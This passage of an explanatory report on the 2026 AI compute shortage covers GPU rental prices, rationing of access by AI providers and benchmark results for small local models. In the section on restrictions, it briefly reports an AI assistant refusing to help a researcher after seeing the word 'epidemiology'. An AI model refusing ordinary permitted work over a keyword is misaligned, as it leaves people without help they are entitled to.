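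The same article gives SemiAnalysis' figures for November as a whole. Contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell by 10%, the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts. SemiAnalysis did not interpret this as weaker demand. For most of 2026, almost all new chips had gone straight into five-year contracts, so the market for shorter ones had nearly stopped and its prices meant little. Three new sources of supply then revived it:

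- An Nvidia programme with several smaller cloud companies was bringing more than 600 megawatts of capacity to the market, mostly for contracts of one to three years.
- SpaceX was building 3 gigawatts, some of it for short rentals without a tenant lined up in advance.
- New American export rules had left about 300 megawatts, previously rented to foreign customers, without a tenant.

The last item is really a loss of demand. The chips already existed, and the rules stopped Chinese companies from renting them in South-East Asia. SemiAnalysis is right that customers elsewhere had not lost interest, but rents fell partly because a government excluded some customers.

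### Comparing April's $4 with November's $15

The rental prices below are for different chips, customers and kinds of contract, so they do not form one series. This matters because they appear to show Blackwell rents nearly quadrupling between April and November.

| Date in 2026 | Chip and source | Dollars per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| February | Blackwell, Ornn | 2.75 |
| Early March | B200, Ornn | 2.31 |
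| April | Blackwell, Ornn | 4.08 |
| Late April | B200, Ornn | 4.95 |
| Before the November cut | Blackwell, small clusters at SpaceX | 15.00–15.50 |
| After the cut | Blackwell, small clusters at SpaceX | 10.00–12.00 |
| 28 November | B200, EconoTimes | 9.52 |
| 28 November | B300, EconoTimes | 10.85 |

The last two prices, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), help to separate the causes. If the $4.08 in April was for a B200, the same chip was 2.3 times as expensive by late November. The B300 cost 14% more than the B200, which explains a little of the remaining difference. SpaceX's old price was about 40% above the B300's.

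Two things could explain that last 40%: small customers may have paid a premium, as SemiAnalysis believes, and the market had fallen since October. If Ornn's 24% decline applies to the B300 price in the table, the chip cost about $14.30 in mid-October, close to what SpaceX was charging. Prices also varied greatly between providers. In March, when Ornn's price was still far lower, some customers were already competing to pay Amazon $14 for B200s on the spot market.

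So more than half of the apparent increase seems to be a real rise in rents, but its size is uncertain. Silicon Data found a much smaller rise between May and November, with the B200's spot price up 28%, one-year contracts up 22% and two-year contracts up 14%, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news item. A 28% rise from Ornn's late-April price would give about $6.30, a third less than the $9.52 in the table. It would give $9.52 only if rents had already climbed above $7 in May.

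Even after the November cuts, rents were far higher than a year earlier. One-year H100 contracts cost between $1.45 and $2.00 in November 2025, and a B200 still cost only $2.31 in March 2026. Anthropic's old H200s, at a discounted price of $5, cost more than twice what the B200 had in March, although the H200 is an older chip.

### Why supply responds slowly

High rental prices encourage companies to build more capacity, but this takes a long time. Heim says that parts makers are slow to expand, which fits SemiAnalysis's reports of a memory shortage and tight capacity for advanced chips at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

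The jump in memory prices in January 2026 also reduced the supply of rental chips in a less direct way. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned purchases because they expected a lower return, which kept chips off the rental market just as demand was accelerating.

Power and buildings take the longest to add. J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, said in the spring that other customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026. A contributor to a CFA UK forum for investment professionals writes more generally that grid connections, permits and construction can take years, and that spending more does not always speed them up.

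Local opposition can add to the delay. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres on nearly all the measures. The national effect is less clear. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) argue in *Datacenters 2027*, a SemiAnalysis report published two weeks before the vote, that bans on construction have had less effect than people assume. They count 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction.

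By the autumn, money had become a constraint as well. Ma (2026) reports in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* that a handful of large cloud companies expected to invest $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. But OpenAI had cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, the rating agency S&P had lowered its outlook for Meta's credit, and a large European bank had nearly reached its lending limit for the sector. The research firm Gartner estimates that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion in revenue by 2030 to justify their investments, but expects AI to bring in at most $3.6 trillion. Analysts at Bank of America thought the safest borrowers still had access to ample capital, so the smaller cloud companies would probably run short first.

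Those companies are also the most exposed to falling rents. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius fell 11% on the day SemiAnalysis sent out its report on SpaceX. If lenders react the same way, lower rents in 2026 could mean fewer new chips for rent in 2028.

### Forecasts for 2027 and after

In June, JPMorgan estimated that chip makers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025. Shipments would grow 43% in 2027, down from 61% in 2026. One of Google's chips counts the same as Nvidia's largest in these totals, and each new generation is faster than the last, so computing power should grow considerably more than the number of chips.

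SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300s, or roughly 2 kilowatts per chip. The 23.3 million chips in JPMorgan's forecast would therefore need about 48 gigawatts, almost exactly the data center capacity that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the world to add in 2027. The investor Brad Gerstner has a "hunch" that only about 25 gigawatts will be built. That would be enough for about half of JPMorgan's chips, although many of them use less power than a GB300. SemiAnalysis responds that 40 sites alone should deliver more than 24 gigawatts in 2027, and that most of these are over halfway finished. It also suggests that the shortage could move from buildings to chips. The chip and building forecasts match so closely that a delay in either would leave some chips or buildings unused.

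Bank of America's analysts predicted in April, when rents were rising fastest, that demand would exceed supply until at least 2029. The unsold servers in November are the first real evidence against this forecast, but they do not refute it, because rents were still well above April's. 2027 will be a better test. If the forecast is right, customers should take up the new chips without a large fall in rents. It would be wrong if rents for large clusters also fell for several months while finished capacity stood empty. Contract rents could give an earlier sign, since they should keep falling into early 2027 if they follow spot prices by about 90 days, as Tunguz estimates.

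### Training, inference and token prices

Rents reflect total demand for chips, and people's requests to AI models are only part of that demand. A laboratory that trains a new model bids for the same chips as a company that runs a chatbot. SpaceX was looking for chips to run Grok because it wanted to use its own chips for training. Moving requests to phones and laptops would free chips for such a company but would not reduce how much training it wants to do, so rents might hardly change.

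The split that Musk describes also matters for rental prices. Training a large model needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, while a single rack can serve a model such as Kimi K2.6, so the small clusters that became cheaper in November are well suited to inference. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the remaining scarcity has more to do with training than with answering people's questions.

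What users pay may also move in the opposite direction from rents. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, shows that token prices fell during 2026 while rents rose. He attributes the fall to cheap open models and to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. The two prices are connected by how much work a chip does in an hour:

chip cost per token = rent per chip-hour ÷ tokens per chip-hour.

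Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.6 implies about 20 million output tokens per chip-hour on short requests. If the chip is always busy, a million tokens cost 20 cents in chip time at April's price of $4.08 an hour and 48 cents at November's $9.52. For agent sessions with 128,000 tokens of input, estimated output is about forty times lower, so the same price rise increases the cost per million tokens from about $8 to about $19. High rents therefore matter little for chat but are a serious expense for long agent work.

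Better software or a smaller model can offset higher rents by producing more tokens per chip-hour, but such gains probably don't explain everything that happened in the autumn. According to Parekh's figures, B200 rents rose 48% between late August and late November, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. To keep the same margin at current rents, Anthropic would have needed to get nearly three times as many tokens from each chip within three months. Phillips concludes that the industry is selling further and further below cost, though that may be too strong for companies with long contracts, which still pay the rents they agreed to earlier.

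Token prices fell even though people used AI more. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that paid token use rose 79% from October to November while the average price fell 39%, so spending grew by only 8%. Low token prices may worsen a shortage, because they encourage use without funding more chips.

### Whether there was still a crunch in December

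The term "compute crunch" fits the rental market of spring 2026, when customers willing to pay the current price could not get chips.

By December, compute was no longer scarce across the whole market. 凤凰网 reports that a buyer could reserve as many as 20,000 GB300s from February 2027 and negotiate the price. The smaller AI companies that had been unable to rent chips for most of the year could now get them, though they were expensive. Large, tightly connected clusters, whose rents were rising if Musk is right, were still scarce, and so were chips that a customer could use immediately.

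The largest AI providers run their services mainly on chips that they own or rent on multi-year contracts, so they can run short of capacity even when rental prices are falling. They can also have spare capacity while prices rise, so a high price does not prove that chatbot requests went unanswered.

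## How providers rationed access in 2026

The limits that providers put on customers show unmet demand more directly than chip rents do. In March and April 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and GitHub (Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code) each reduced some customers' access. Anthropic raised its limits again in May, and GitHub reopened sign-ups in June. OpenAI never brought back its video service, Sora, and Google's cap on Meta was still in force in late June.

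### Why flat-rate plans fail

Heim explained that flat fees fail for AI because the provider's costs rise with use. He adds in the Scientific American interview that growth in users multiplies with growth in use per person, so if ten times as many people each use AI ten times as heavily, the provider needs close to 100 times as much compute.

Agents greatly widened the gap between subscription fees and the cost of usage. OpenClaw lets people run AI agents around the clock, and The Next Web (2026) estimates that one agent running for a full day can use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of tokens at Anthropic's API prices, the per-token rates that software developers pay. A subscriber to the $200 Max plan pays about $6.67 a day, so that usage would equal the daily fees of 150 to 750 subscribers. This is an extreme case, and the plan's quotas would presumably have stopped the agent much earlier. API prices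 also include a profit margin, so they are higher than the provider's own costs. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, a subscriber who used the agent every day for coding and office work put the metered cost at $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 a month, which is several times the fee.

Heim thinks companies prefer quotas to higher prices because quotas still give everyone some access. A provider can also make each request cheaper to serve by using a smaller model, or by having the model reason less so that it writes fewer tokens before it answers. ChatGPT's default setting, Auto, decides which model answers each question, and Anthropic made its smaller Sonnet model the default. Alderson, who blogs about AI infrastructure, reports that Anthropic lowered the default effort of its Opus 4.6 model to medium. Anthropic also temporarily removed three older models from Claude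 Code, its coding agent, and switched off suggested prompts. Removing old models probably saves more than it seems to, because each model in service needs its own parameters in memory and its own batches of requests.

Customers can tell when they reach a quota, but if a provider gives them a smaller model or less reasoning, they may get worse answers without knowing why. The announced quotas therefore understate how much rationing took place.

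Providers can also move demand to quieter hours. From 13 to 28 March, Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) doubled what customers could use in a five-hour session, except between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays.

### Claude's limits from March to October

Before that offer ended, Anthropic began using up the five-hour allowance of customers on the free, Pro and Max plans faster during the same six weekday hours, though their weekly allowance stayed the same. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), an employee explained the change in a thread on X after days of complaints, and estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before. The change affected subscribers to the $20 Pro plan most, while only about 2% of those on the $200 plan would notice a real difference.

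The cut in Claude Code lasted about six weeks. On 6 May, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it was ending the cut for Pro and Max subscribers and doubling the five-hour allowance. It said recent compute deals had made this possible, chiefly one for all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has over 220,000 Nvidia chips. 9to5Google noted that only the free plan got no increase. A week later, Anthropic also raised the weekly allowance.

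| Period in 2026 | Five-hour allowance in Claude Code | Weekly allowance in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Late March to 5 May | Used up faster at weekday peak hours | Standard |
| 6 to 12 May | Doubled, with no peak-hour reduction | Standard |
| 13 May to 13 September | As above | 50% above standard |
| From 14 September | As above | 25% above standard |
| From 30 October | No cap for verified $200 subscribers | 25% above standard |

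The 50% increase was temporary. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) gave 19 August as its last day, but the company later extended it until September, when a permanent 25% increase replaced it. Reece (2026), a software developer, read the notice several times before concluding that it was bad news. The new limits were 17% lower than August's (1.25 ÷ 1.5 is about 0.83) but 25% higher than April's. The last change in the table comes from EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026), which adds that newer accounts could still face the cap for a time.

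Users of third-party tools fared worse. On 3 April, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, announced that Claude's flat-fee subscriptions would no longer cover third-party agents such as OpenClaw. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) explains that people could still run every Claude model in those tools, but had to pay by use, through the API or a new "extra usage" charge. Anthropic gave subscribers a one-time credit to soften the change. When it announced higher limits in May, it did not restore coverage for these tools.

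### Sora, Copilot and Gemini

OpenAI announced on 24 March that it was closing Sora. A spokesperson linked the decision to growing demand for compute, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*. The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the date developers lose access. Sora had been using significant compute, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and The Decoder reports that OpenAI wanted to move that compute to coding tools and business customers. Its coding assistant, Codex, reached four million weekly developers that spring.

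OpenAI removed a five-hour cap on Codex for ChatGPT Plus subscribers in the summer and brought it back in late August, according to *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026), a collection of user complaints from the critical blog The AI Downside.

On 20 April, GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers to the Pro, Pro+ and Student plans of Copilot, its coding assistant. Copilot Free stayed open. Existing subscribers kept their plans but got tighter limits. Pro subscribers also lost Anthropic's Opus models, the newest of which remained available only on Pro+, at $39 a month. GitHub offered refunds, but The Next Web's *GitHub freezes new Copilot sign-ups as agentic AI breaks the economics* noted that the company gave no date for resuming sales. On 17 June, GitHub's *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026) announced a gradual return, with an option to pay for use beyond the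 plan.

Google told Meta around March that it could not sell the company all the Gemini capacity it wanted, according to a Financial Times report cited in Sultan's *Google limits Meta’s use of its Gemini AI models, FT reports* (2026). The shortfall delayed some of Meta's internal projects and affected other Google clients to a lesser extent. Meta used Gemini for coding, customer service, advertisers' chatbots and finding scams, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly capped Meta's use of Gemini AI for coding and chatbots* (2026). Meta told its staff to use tokens more efficiently and, according to Constantin's *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026), moved some of the work to its own model, Muse Spark.

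The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, and both companies declined to comment. The closest thing to an official statement came in April, when Pichai told an analyst on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that Google was short of compute in the near term and that its cloud revenue would have been higher if it could have met demand. He did not name Meta. It is unclear whether Google has lifted the cap since June.

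### Shortage or profit margins

Companies that limit their customers have a reason to blame a shortage, which sounds better than a wish to earn more from each subscriber. The software developer Kent Beck, in *Starving Genies*, doubts that chips or buildings explain the limits. His starting point is that the providers tightened them at the same time, and he rules out the possible causes one by one:

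- Chips cannot be the bottleneck, because Google and Amazon make their own and Anthropic has a preferential supply agreement.
- Data centres cannot be, because companies with different sites would run out of space and power at different times.
- The cost of serving users cannot be, because investors would cover it.

Beck's remaining explanation is that investors have limited patience. Companies restrict usage to show them a path to profit, and they do it together because they depend on the same kind of investor.

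None of these steps guarantees enough compute. A company that designs its own chips still needs a manufacturer, usually TSMC, and the same scarce memory other companies use. Companies with different sites can run short at the same time if demand jumps for all of them, which is roughly what happened when coding agents spread. GitHub's case was also linked to Anthropic's, since Copilot sold access to Anthropic's models. Capital doesn't help a company that can't find chips to rent, and on-demand H100s had sold out in February.

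The tightening was also less uniform than Beck suggests. Codex still offered more use for the money than Claude Code that spring, which Heim attributes to OpenAI having more compute. A reader who replied to Beck noticed that long agent sessions suffered more than single requests, and took this as a sign of strained infrastructure. But long sessions cost the most to run, so a company worried only about its margins would also restrict them first.

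Limits that vary by hour are better evidence of a chip shortage than limits that stay the same all day. If chips are short, limits should be tightest when most people are working, and they should also apply to customers who pay per token. A provider that only wants to protect its margins has reason to limit flat-rate plans at all hours but not per-token access, where more use brings in more revenue.

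By this test, Anthropic's peak-hour cut suggests that the company was short of capacity. It left the weekly allowance unchanged, so customers who moved work from morning to evening still used almost as many tokens. The cut covered 30 of the week's 168 hours (18%), which suggests a shortage at busy times but is little evidence about the rest of the week. Heim notes that user requests peak while people are awake, whereas training runs continuously.

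Customers who paid by the token faced limits too. ITPro's *Anthropic is increasing Claude Code usage limits* reports that developers on the API's first tier could send Opus models only 30,000 input tokens a minute until May, when Anthropic raised the limit to 500,000. In Epoch AI's calculation, a typical agent request has 25,000 input tokens. If all of them counted towards the limit, a developer could send about one such request a minute before the change and 20 afterwards. Other reasons providers may have for capping small accounts, such as fraud, don't explain a nearly seventeenfold increase on the day of the SpaceX deal.

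The timing is slightly odd because the new limits took effect at once, while Anthropic expected to get the SpaceX chips within a month. It may have been using capacity from its other deals, or accepted some strain for a few weeks to avoid losing customers to Codex.

Google's cap on Meta is the strongest evidence of a physical shortage, if the Financial Times' sources are right, because Meta wanted to buy more capacity and Google turned down the sale. Google also agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for capacity, about $11 billion a year, and is unlikely to have done so just to impress investors. Still, executives present scarcity as good news. In July, Pichai called it "a sign of momentum and rapid adoption", according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of that quarter's earnings call.

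The exclusion of OpenClaw looks much more like a pricing decision, because anyone who paid by use could still run the same models in the same tools. Cherny mentioned capacity and said Anthropic was prioritizing customers of its own products and its API. But Axios points out that moving developers to metered billing also gave the company more control over its prices and margins.

GitHub cited both limited capacity and cost in one announcement. It set limits per session mainly to keep the service from overloading at peak times, and limits per week because long, parallel agent runs had become too expensive. It said a handful of requests could now cost more than a month's subscription. When sign-ups reopened in June, GitHub announced new ways to charge for extra use but did not mention new capacity, so cost was probably the main reason for the pause. Either reason could explain why OpenAI closed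 Sora. It needed chips for Codex, but it might have closed a costly video app anyway.

A chip shortage also gives providers a financial reason to restrict subscribers first, because each token used under a flat fee is one they can't sell at the API price. That fits most of what happened in the spring. It fits weekly quotas less well, because Anthropic and GitHub kept them after the worst of the shortage had passed. A flat fee can't pay for unlimited use however many chips there are, so weekly quotas will probably outlast any shortage. For people who regularly hit those quotas, the case for a local model depends more on price than on scarcity.

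### Restrictions that more chips would not lift

Customers could also lose access to a model because a company or government restricted who could use it. In late June, *Google*, a Fortune newsletter (Nusca, 2026), mentioned reports that the White House was close to letting Anthropic restore access to Claude Fable 5. *‘A Very Efficient Way to Burn Your Money’* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to "a limited set of organizations" on 3 September. The same post describes a Swiss researcher whose AI assistant refused to help after reading the word "epidemiology".

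The post lists these cases alongside complaints about usage caps and surcharges, which may feel much the same to a customer, but more data centres would not have changed the White House's decision or the assistant's refusal. A faster laptop could not have run the two models either, because their developers do not publish the parameters. Counts of complaints about lost access therefore overstate how much of it was due to scarce compute.

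### Who is served first

The quotas of 2026 mostly protected paying customers, and gave more protection to those who paid more, although Heim describes quotas as a way to give everyone some access. GitHub (2026) said it had paused sign-ups to maintain service for existing paying customers. Anthropic's peak-hour cut mainly affected its $20 subscribers, and its free users got nothing from the increases in May. In October, only people on the $200 plan were exempt from the five-hour cap.

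Charging by the token removes the waiting but favours users who can afford it. The subscriber in Forrester's account found $25 to $50 a day unacceptable even though the agent was doing useful work, while a company that pays programmers' salaries might find that trivial.

Long contracts favour customers who planned ahead and could commit. In April, Google had $462 billion of signed but undelivered cloud orders, and it expected to turn just over half into revenue within 24 months. Pichai told analysts that he starts with the compute that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, needs to develop leading models. He then works from long-range plans for Search, YouTube and the cloud business, guided by the return on capital. Alderson advises companies to sign contracts of a year or more with AI providers. He admits that this is far harder for individuals and suggests they avoid relying on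 a single provider.

Cheaper models were not always easier to get. Alderson found that Alibaba's cloud service was delivering Qwen3.5, one of the company's own open-weight models, at a median of 6 tokens per second, far below the 35 that Epoch AI considers acceptable.

There is very little evidence on how the rationing affected students, small firms or people in poorer countries. The clearest case is GitHub's Student plan, which closed to newcomers for at least eight weeks in the spring. GitHub did not say how many people it turned away, and students could still use Copilot Free. The low per-minute API limits before May may have constrained small firms, since new developers usually start on the first tier, but there is no count of how many firms needed more.

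Anthropic broke down its figures on the peak-hour cut by subscription plan, not by country or income, but the hours suggest where it was felt most. The cut applied from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time, which is most of the working day in São Paulo and the afternoon in Lagos. In Delhi it ran from 5:30 to 11:30 p.m., so Indian office workers largely escaped it because of their time zone rather than their wealth. The location of new data centres may matter more in the long run. In its May announcement, Anthropic mentions additional capacity for serving Claude in Asia and Europe, chiefly to meet business customers' legal requirements, and none in Africa or Latin America.

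## What small models can answer

People who keep reaching a provider's limits could run a model on their own computer instead, if its answers are good enough. In the largest test of this, *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon and colleagues sent about a million requests to more than 20 small models. They report that for 88.7% of the requests, at least one of the models answered correctly. The best single model answered 71.3% correctly, but it needs more memory than most laptops have.

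### How the test worked

The researchers called a model small if it had at most 20 billion active parameters. They took most of their models from four families (Alibaba's Qwen3, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4.0) and their requests from four datasets:

- WildChat: 500,000 prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT.
- NaturalReasoning: 500,000 open questions with reference answers, mostly about science, mathematics or computing.
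- MMLU Pro: 12,000 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, with ten options each.
- SuperGPQA: 26,500 multiple-choice questions from 285 graduate-level subjects.

Every request was a single question with a single answer. The researchers left out chat prompts that weren't in English and anything over 32,000 characters (roughly 8,000 tokens).

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark. For the open reasoning questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference and returned "true" or "false". Chat prompts often have no single correct answer, so GPT-4o compared the small model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters. It chose one of five verdicts, and the small model passed if it won or tied. (The paper's list of limitations calls Qwen3-235B the judge, but the appendix that prints the judging instructions names GPT-4o.)

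A small model fails the chat test if its reply is slightly worse than Qwen3-235B's, even though that reply may be all the user needs. But it passes if both replies are equally wrong, because a tie counts as a pass.

The test also cannot distinguish between strong models. GPT-5 passed on 81.9% of the chat prompts and GPT-OSS-120B on 89.2%, although hardly anyone would call GPT-OSS-120B the better chatbot. Part of the problem may be the judge, GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024. In Epoch AI's benchmark data, GPT-4o scored 49% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B scored 62%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe their measure as a win rate against frontier models, the most capable ones available, but a pass on a chat prompt means that GPT-4o rated the small model's reply at least as highly as Qwen3-235B's.

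### What the averages contain

The table gives the results for five open-weight models and two closed ones. The memory column uses Epoch AI's estimate that a model compressed to 4 bits takes about 0.54 bytes per parameter.

| Model | Memory for parameters at 4 bits | Chat | Open reasoning | MMLU Pro | SuperGPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not public | 89.5% | 77.9% | 87.4% | 66.5% | 80.3% |
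| GPT-5 | not public | 81.9% | 82.9% | 86.5% | 64.4% | 78.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65 GB | 89.2% | 65.0% | 78.3% | 55.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18 GB | 76.1% | 69.7% | 77.9% | 56.5% | 70.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12 GB | 77.3% | 67.3% | 73.4% | 48.9% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8 GB | 48.9% | 60.0% | 75.6% | 56.2% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 GB | 50.2% | 57.9% | 73.3% | 51.8% | 58.3% |

Scores differ between parts of the paper, sometimes by a point or more. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, has 72.0% here and 71.3% in the headline result. Both figures give the four datasets equal weight, so the two multiple-choice sets make up half of the average even though they contain less than 4% of the requests. If every request counted equally, GPT-OSS-120B would score about 76%.

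In a much-quoted comparison from the same paper, the best small model answered 23.2% of requests in 2023, 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. Models improved a great deal in those two years, but the machines running them also got bigger. The 2023 model, Mixtral 8x7B, fitted on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The 2025 model, GPT-OSS-120B, needs about 65 gigabytes for its parameters alone, slightly more than a 64-gigabyte computer can hold, and the researchers ran it on a Mac with 128. Progress was slower at a fixed size, from 48.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, the 2024 model, to 57.5% for Qwen3-8B a year later.

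Models that fit on a smaller machine score only a little lower on average. Qwen3-32B comes within two points of GPT-OSS-120B and needs only 18 gigabytes of memory. All 32 billion of its parameters are active, which puts it over the paper's size limit and makes it slow. An M4 Max, with the 546 gigabytes per second of bandwidth that Saad-Falcon and colleagues list, could read those parameters only about 30 times a second. GPT-OSS-20B is faster, needs 12 gigabytes and scores 66.7%. The main benefit of the 128-gigabyte machine is better chat, with a pass rate of 89% instead of about 77%. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B do much worse at chat and lose about half of their comparisons.

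The scores for the Qwen models are probably a little higher than a laptop owner would get, because they seem to come from uncompressed versions. In a separate test on SuperGPQA, Qwen3-14B scored 54.5% at 16 bits and 49.0% at 4 bits. The 4-bit version still slightly beat the uncompressed Qwen3-4B, which scored 48.5%, so someone short of memory usually does better with a larger, heavily compressed model.

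### Why the best of many models beats any one of them

To reach 88.7%, someone would have to pick the right model for every request before seeing any answers. A set of models scores well by this measure even if each of them is mediocre. If *N* models each have a chance *p* of being right, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

MMLU Pro has ten options per question, so a model guessing at random has a 10% chance of being right, and 20 such models would together cover 88% of the test (1 − 0.9^20). The real set covered 92.4%. Most of that must be knowledge, since GPT-OSS-120B alone scored about 80% and real models tend to make the same mistakes. But a lucky guess counts the same as an answer the model knew. Chance has an even stronger effect in chat, where five models that each had an even chance of winning or tying would cover 97% of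 prompts.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge this when they explain why their small models, taken together, beat the frontier models on three of the four datasets. The comparison looks more favorable to the small models than the researchers describe. They say the frontier side could also choose among three models, but the scores they report for it on those datasets (82.9%, 87.4% and 66.5%) exactly match those of the best single closed model on each. It seems one closed model was chosen for each whole dataset, while a new small model could be chosen for every question. By the same measure, GPT-5 alone covers 78.9%, ten points less than the small models together, but that gap is not a fair comparison of ability.

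Part of the gain is real, because models with different training can answer different questions. Software that could predict which model suits a request would get some of that gain, but it would have to keep several models on the device and load them as needed.

The paper's simulation of devices and data centres working together gives a lower figure, 80.7%. It also assumes a perfect choice of model, but from only four, which together need about 27 gigabytes. The figure is the average of two results in an appendix, which reports that 98.4% of the chat prompts and 63.0% of the NaturalReasoning questions could be answered by at least one small model.

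The 63.0% figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. GPT-OSS-20B alone scored 67.3% on the same dataset, and a set that includes it can't do worse. The full set scores 88.3% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If 63.0% is correct, the headline figure of 88.7% falls to about 83%.

The 80.7% also depends on the researchers' decision to sample equal numbers of chat and reasoning prompts, 500,000 of each. They cite a finding that 77% of ChatGPT queries are about practical guidance, information or writing. If those resemble the WildChat prompts and the rest resemble NaturalReasoning, coverage rises to 90%. For a company whose staff mostly send technical problems, coverage would be closer to 63%.

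### Results on an iPhone

Few people own a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, so a small experiment on an iPhone 16 Pro may be a better guide to what most users could do today. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran three models on the phone, using a subset of their requests. Qwen3-4B at 4 bits gave the best practical result, answering 38.0% correctly and taking 36.8 seconds per request. Gemma 3 4B scored 32.0% and IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny 28.5%, both at about half a minute per request.

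On the Mac, the same Qwen model at the same precision took 3.5 seconds and scored 44.5%. The researchers attribute the phone's lower score to its compression format and limited memory. Less compression raised accuracy on the phone but lengthened the wait to 55 seconds at 8 bits and 92 seconds at 16. The 16-bit result is puzzling because 4 billion parameters at that precision take up 8 gigabytes, which is all the memory the phone has.

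The paper says an 8-gigabyte phone can hold models of up to 14 billion parameters. At 4 bits, a 14-billion-parameter model would fill about 7.6 gigabytes and leave almost nothing for the operating system, so around 4 billion parameters is a more realistic limit. The phone used far less power than the Mac, and the paper suggests using it for the lightest requests. A score of 38% on a mixed set doesn't rule that out, since the phone may handle the easiest requests well, but someone would have to know in advance which requests those are.

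Google also builds its small Gemini Nano model into the Chrome browser. In *Using Local (AI) Compute To Reduce Reliance On Frontier Models* (2026), Chris Green, who writes about search marketing, found that the model could handle some routine tasks in that field but not others.

### Results with agents

An agent builds on its earlier answers, so one mistake can spoil the whole task. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested this on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 80 command-line tasks from TerminalBenchV2. They ran each model in compressed form on the Mac and at full precision on a server with eight H100s.

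| Test | Model | Correct on Mac | Correct on server | Seconds on Mac | Seconds on server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.5 | 14.2% | 16.4% | 51.6 | 4.7 |
| GAIA | Qwen3-30B | 6.4% | 8.6% | 13.4 | 1.2 |
| TerminalBenchV2 | MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.5% | 39.7% | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| TerminalBenchV2 | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.2% | 30.4% | 31.5 | 3.0 |

The researchers conclude that a given model loses only about two points of accuracy when it moves from a server to a Mac. They tested no closed models here, so this result doesn't measure how much accuracy a user would lose by replacing Claude or GPT-5 with a model that fits on the Mac. Even on the server, the open models failed most of the tasks.

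The Mac was about 11 times slower, which matters more for an agent than for a chat because the user has to wait for every step. The accuracy loss is exactly 2.2 points in all four rows, which is odd given that the uncertainty on each score is between 2 and 4 points. The researchers call the experiment, which had only 245 tasks, a sanity check.

### Newer models for laptops

All the models in the main experiment date from October 2025 or earlier. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models, so the 71.3% figure has no 2026 equivalent. The evidence for 2026 consists of developers' benchmarks and users' reports.

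One of those people is the developer Piotr Migdał, who had found earlier local models disappointing. In *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, Migdał (2026) calls the model the first local one that makes sense to him as a general intelligence. He tried it on writing under artificial constraints, which he says required the very expensive GPT-4.5 a year earlier. The model runs on a MacBook, though it made his hot.

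Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 in two sizes that show the trade-off between speed and answer quality on a laptop. The version with 27 billion parameters uses all of them for every token. The other has 35 billion, so it needs more memory, but it runs much faster because it uses only 3 billion per token. Migdał recommends the slower one because it gives better answers.

Inkling 2 Mini, which Thinking Machines Lab released on 20 November, is built for speed. It has 26 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, and runs on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory (Faisal, 2026, *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini*). On two older gaming cards it generates around 200 tokens per second, compared with the 35 that Epoch AI considers the minimum.

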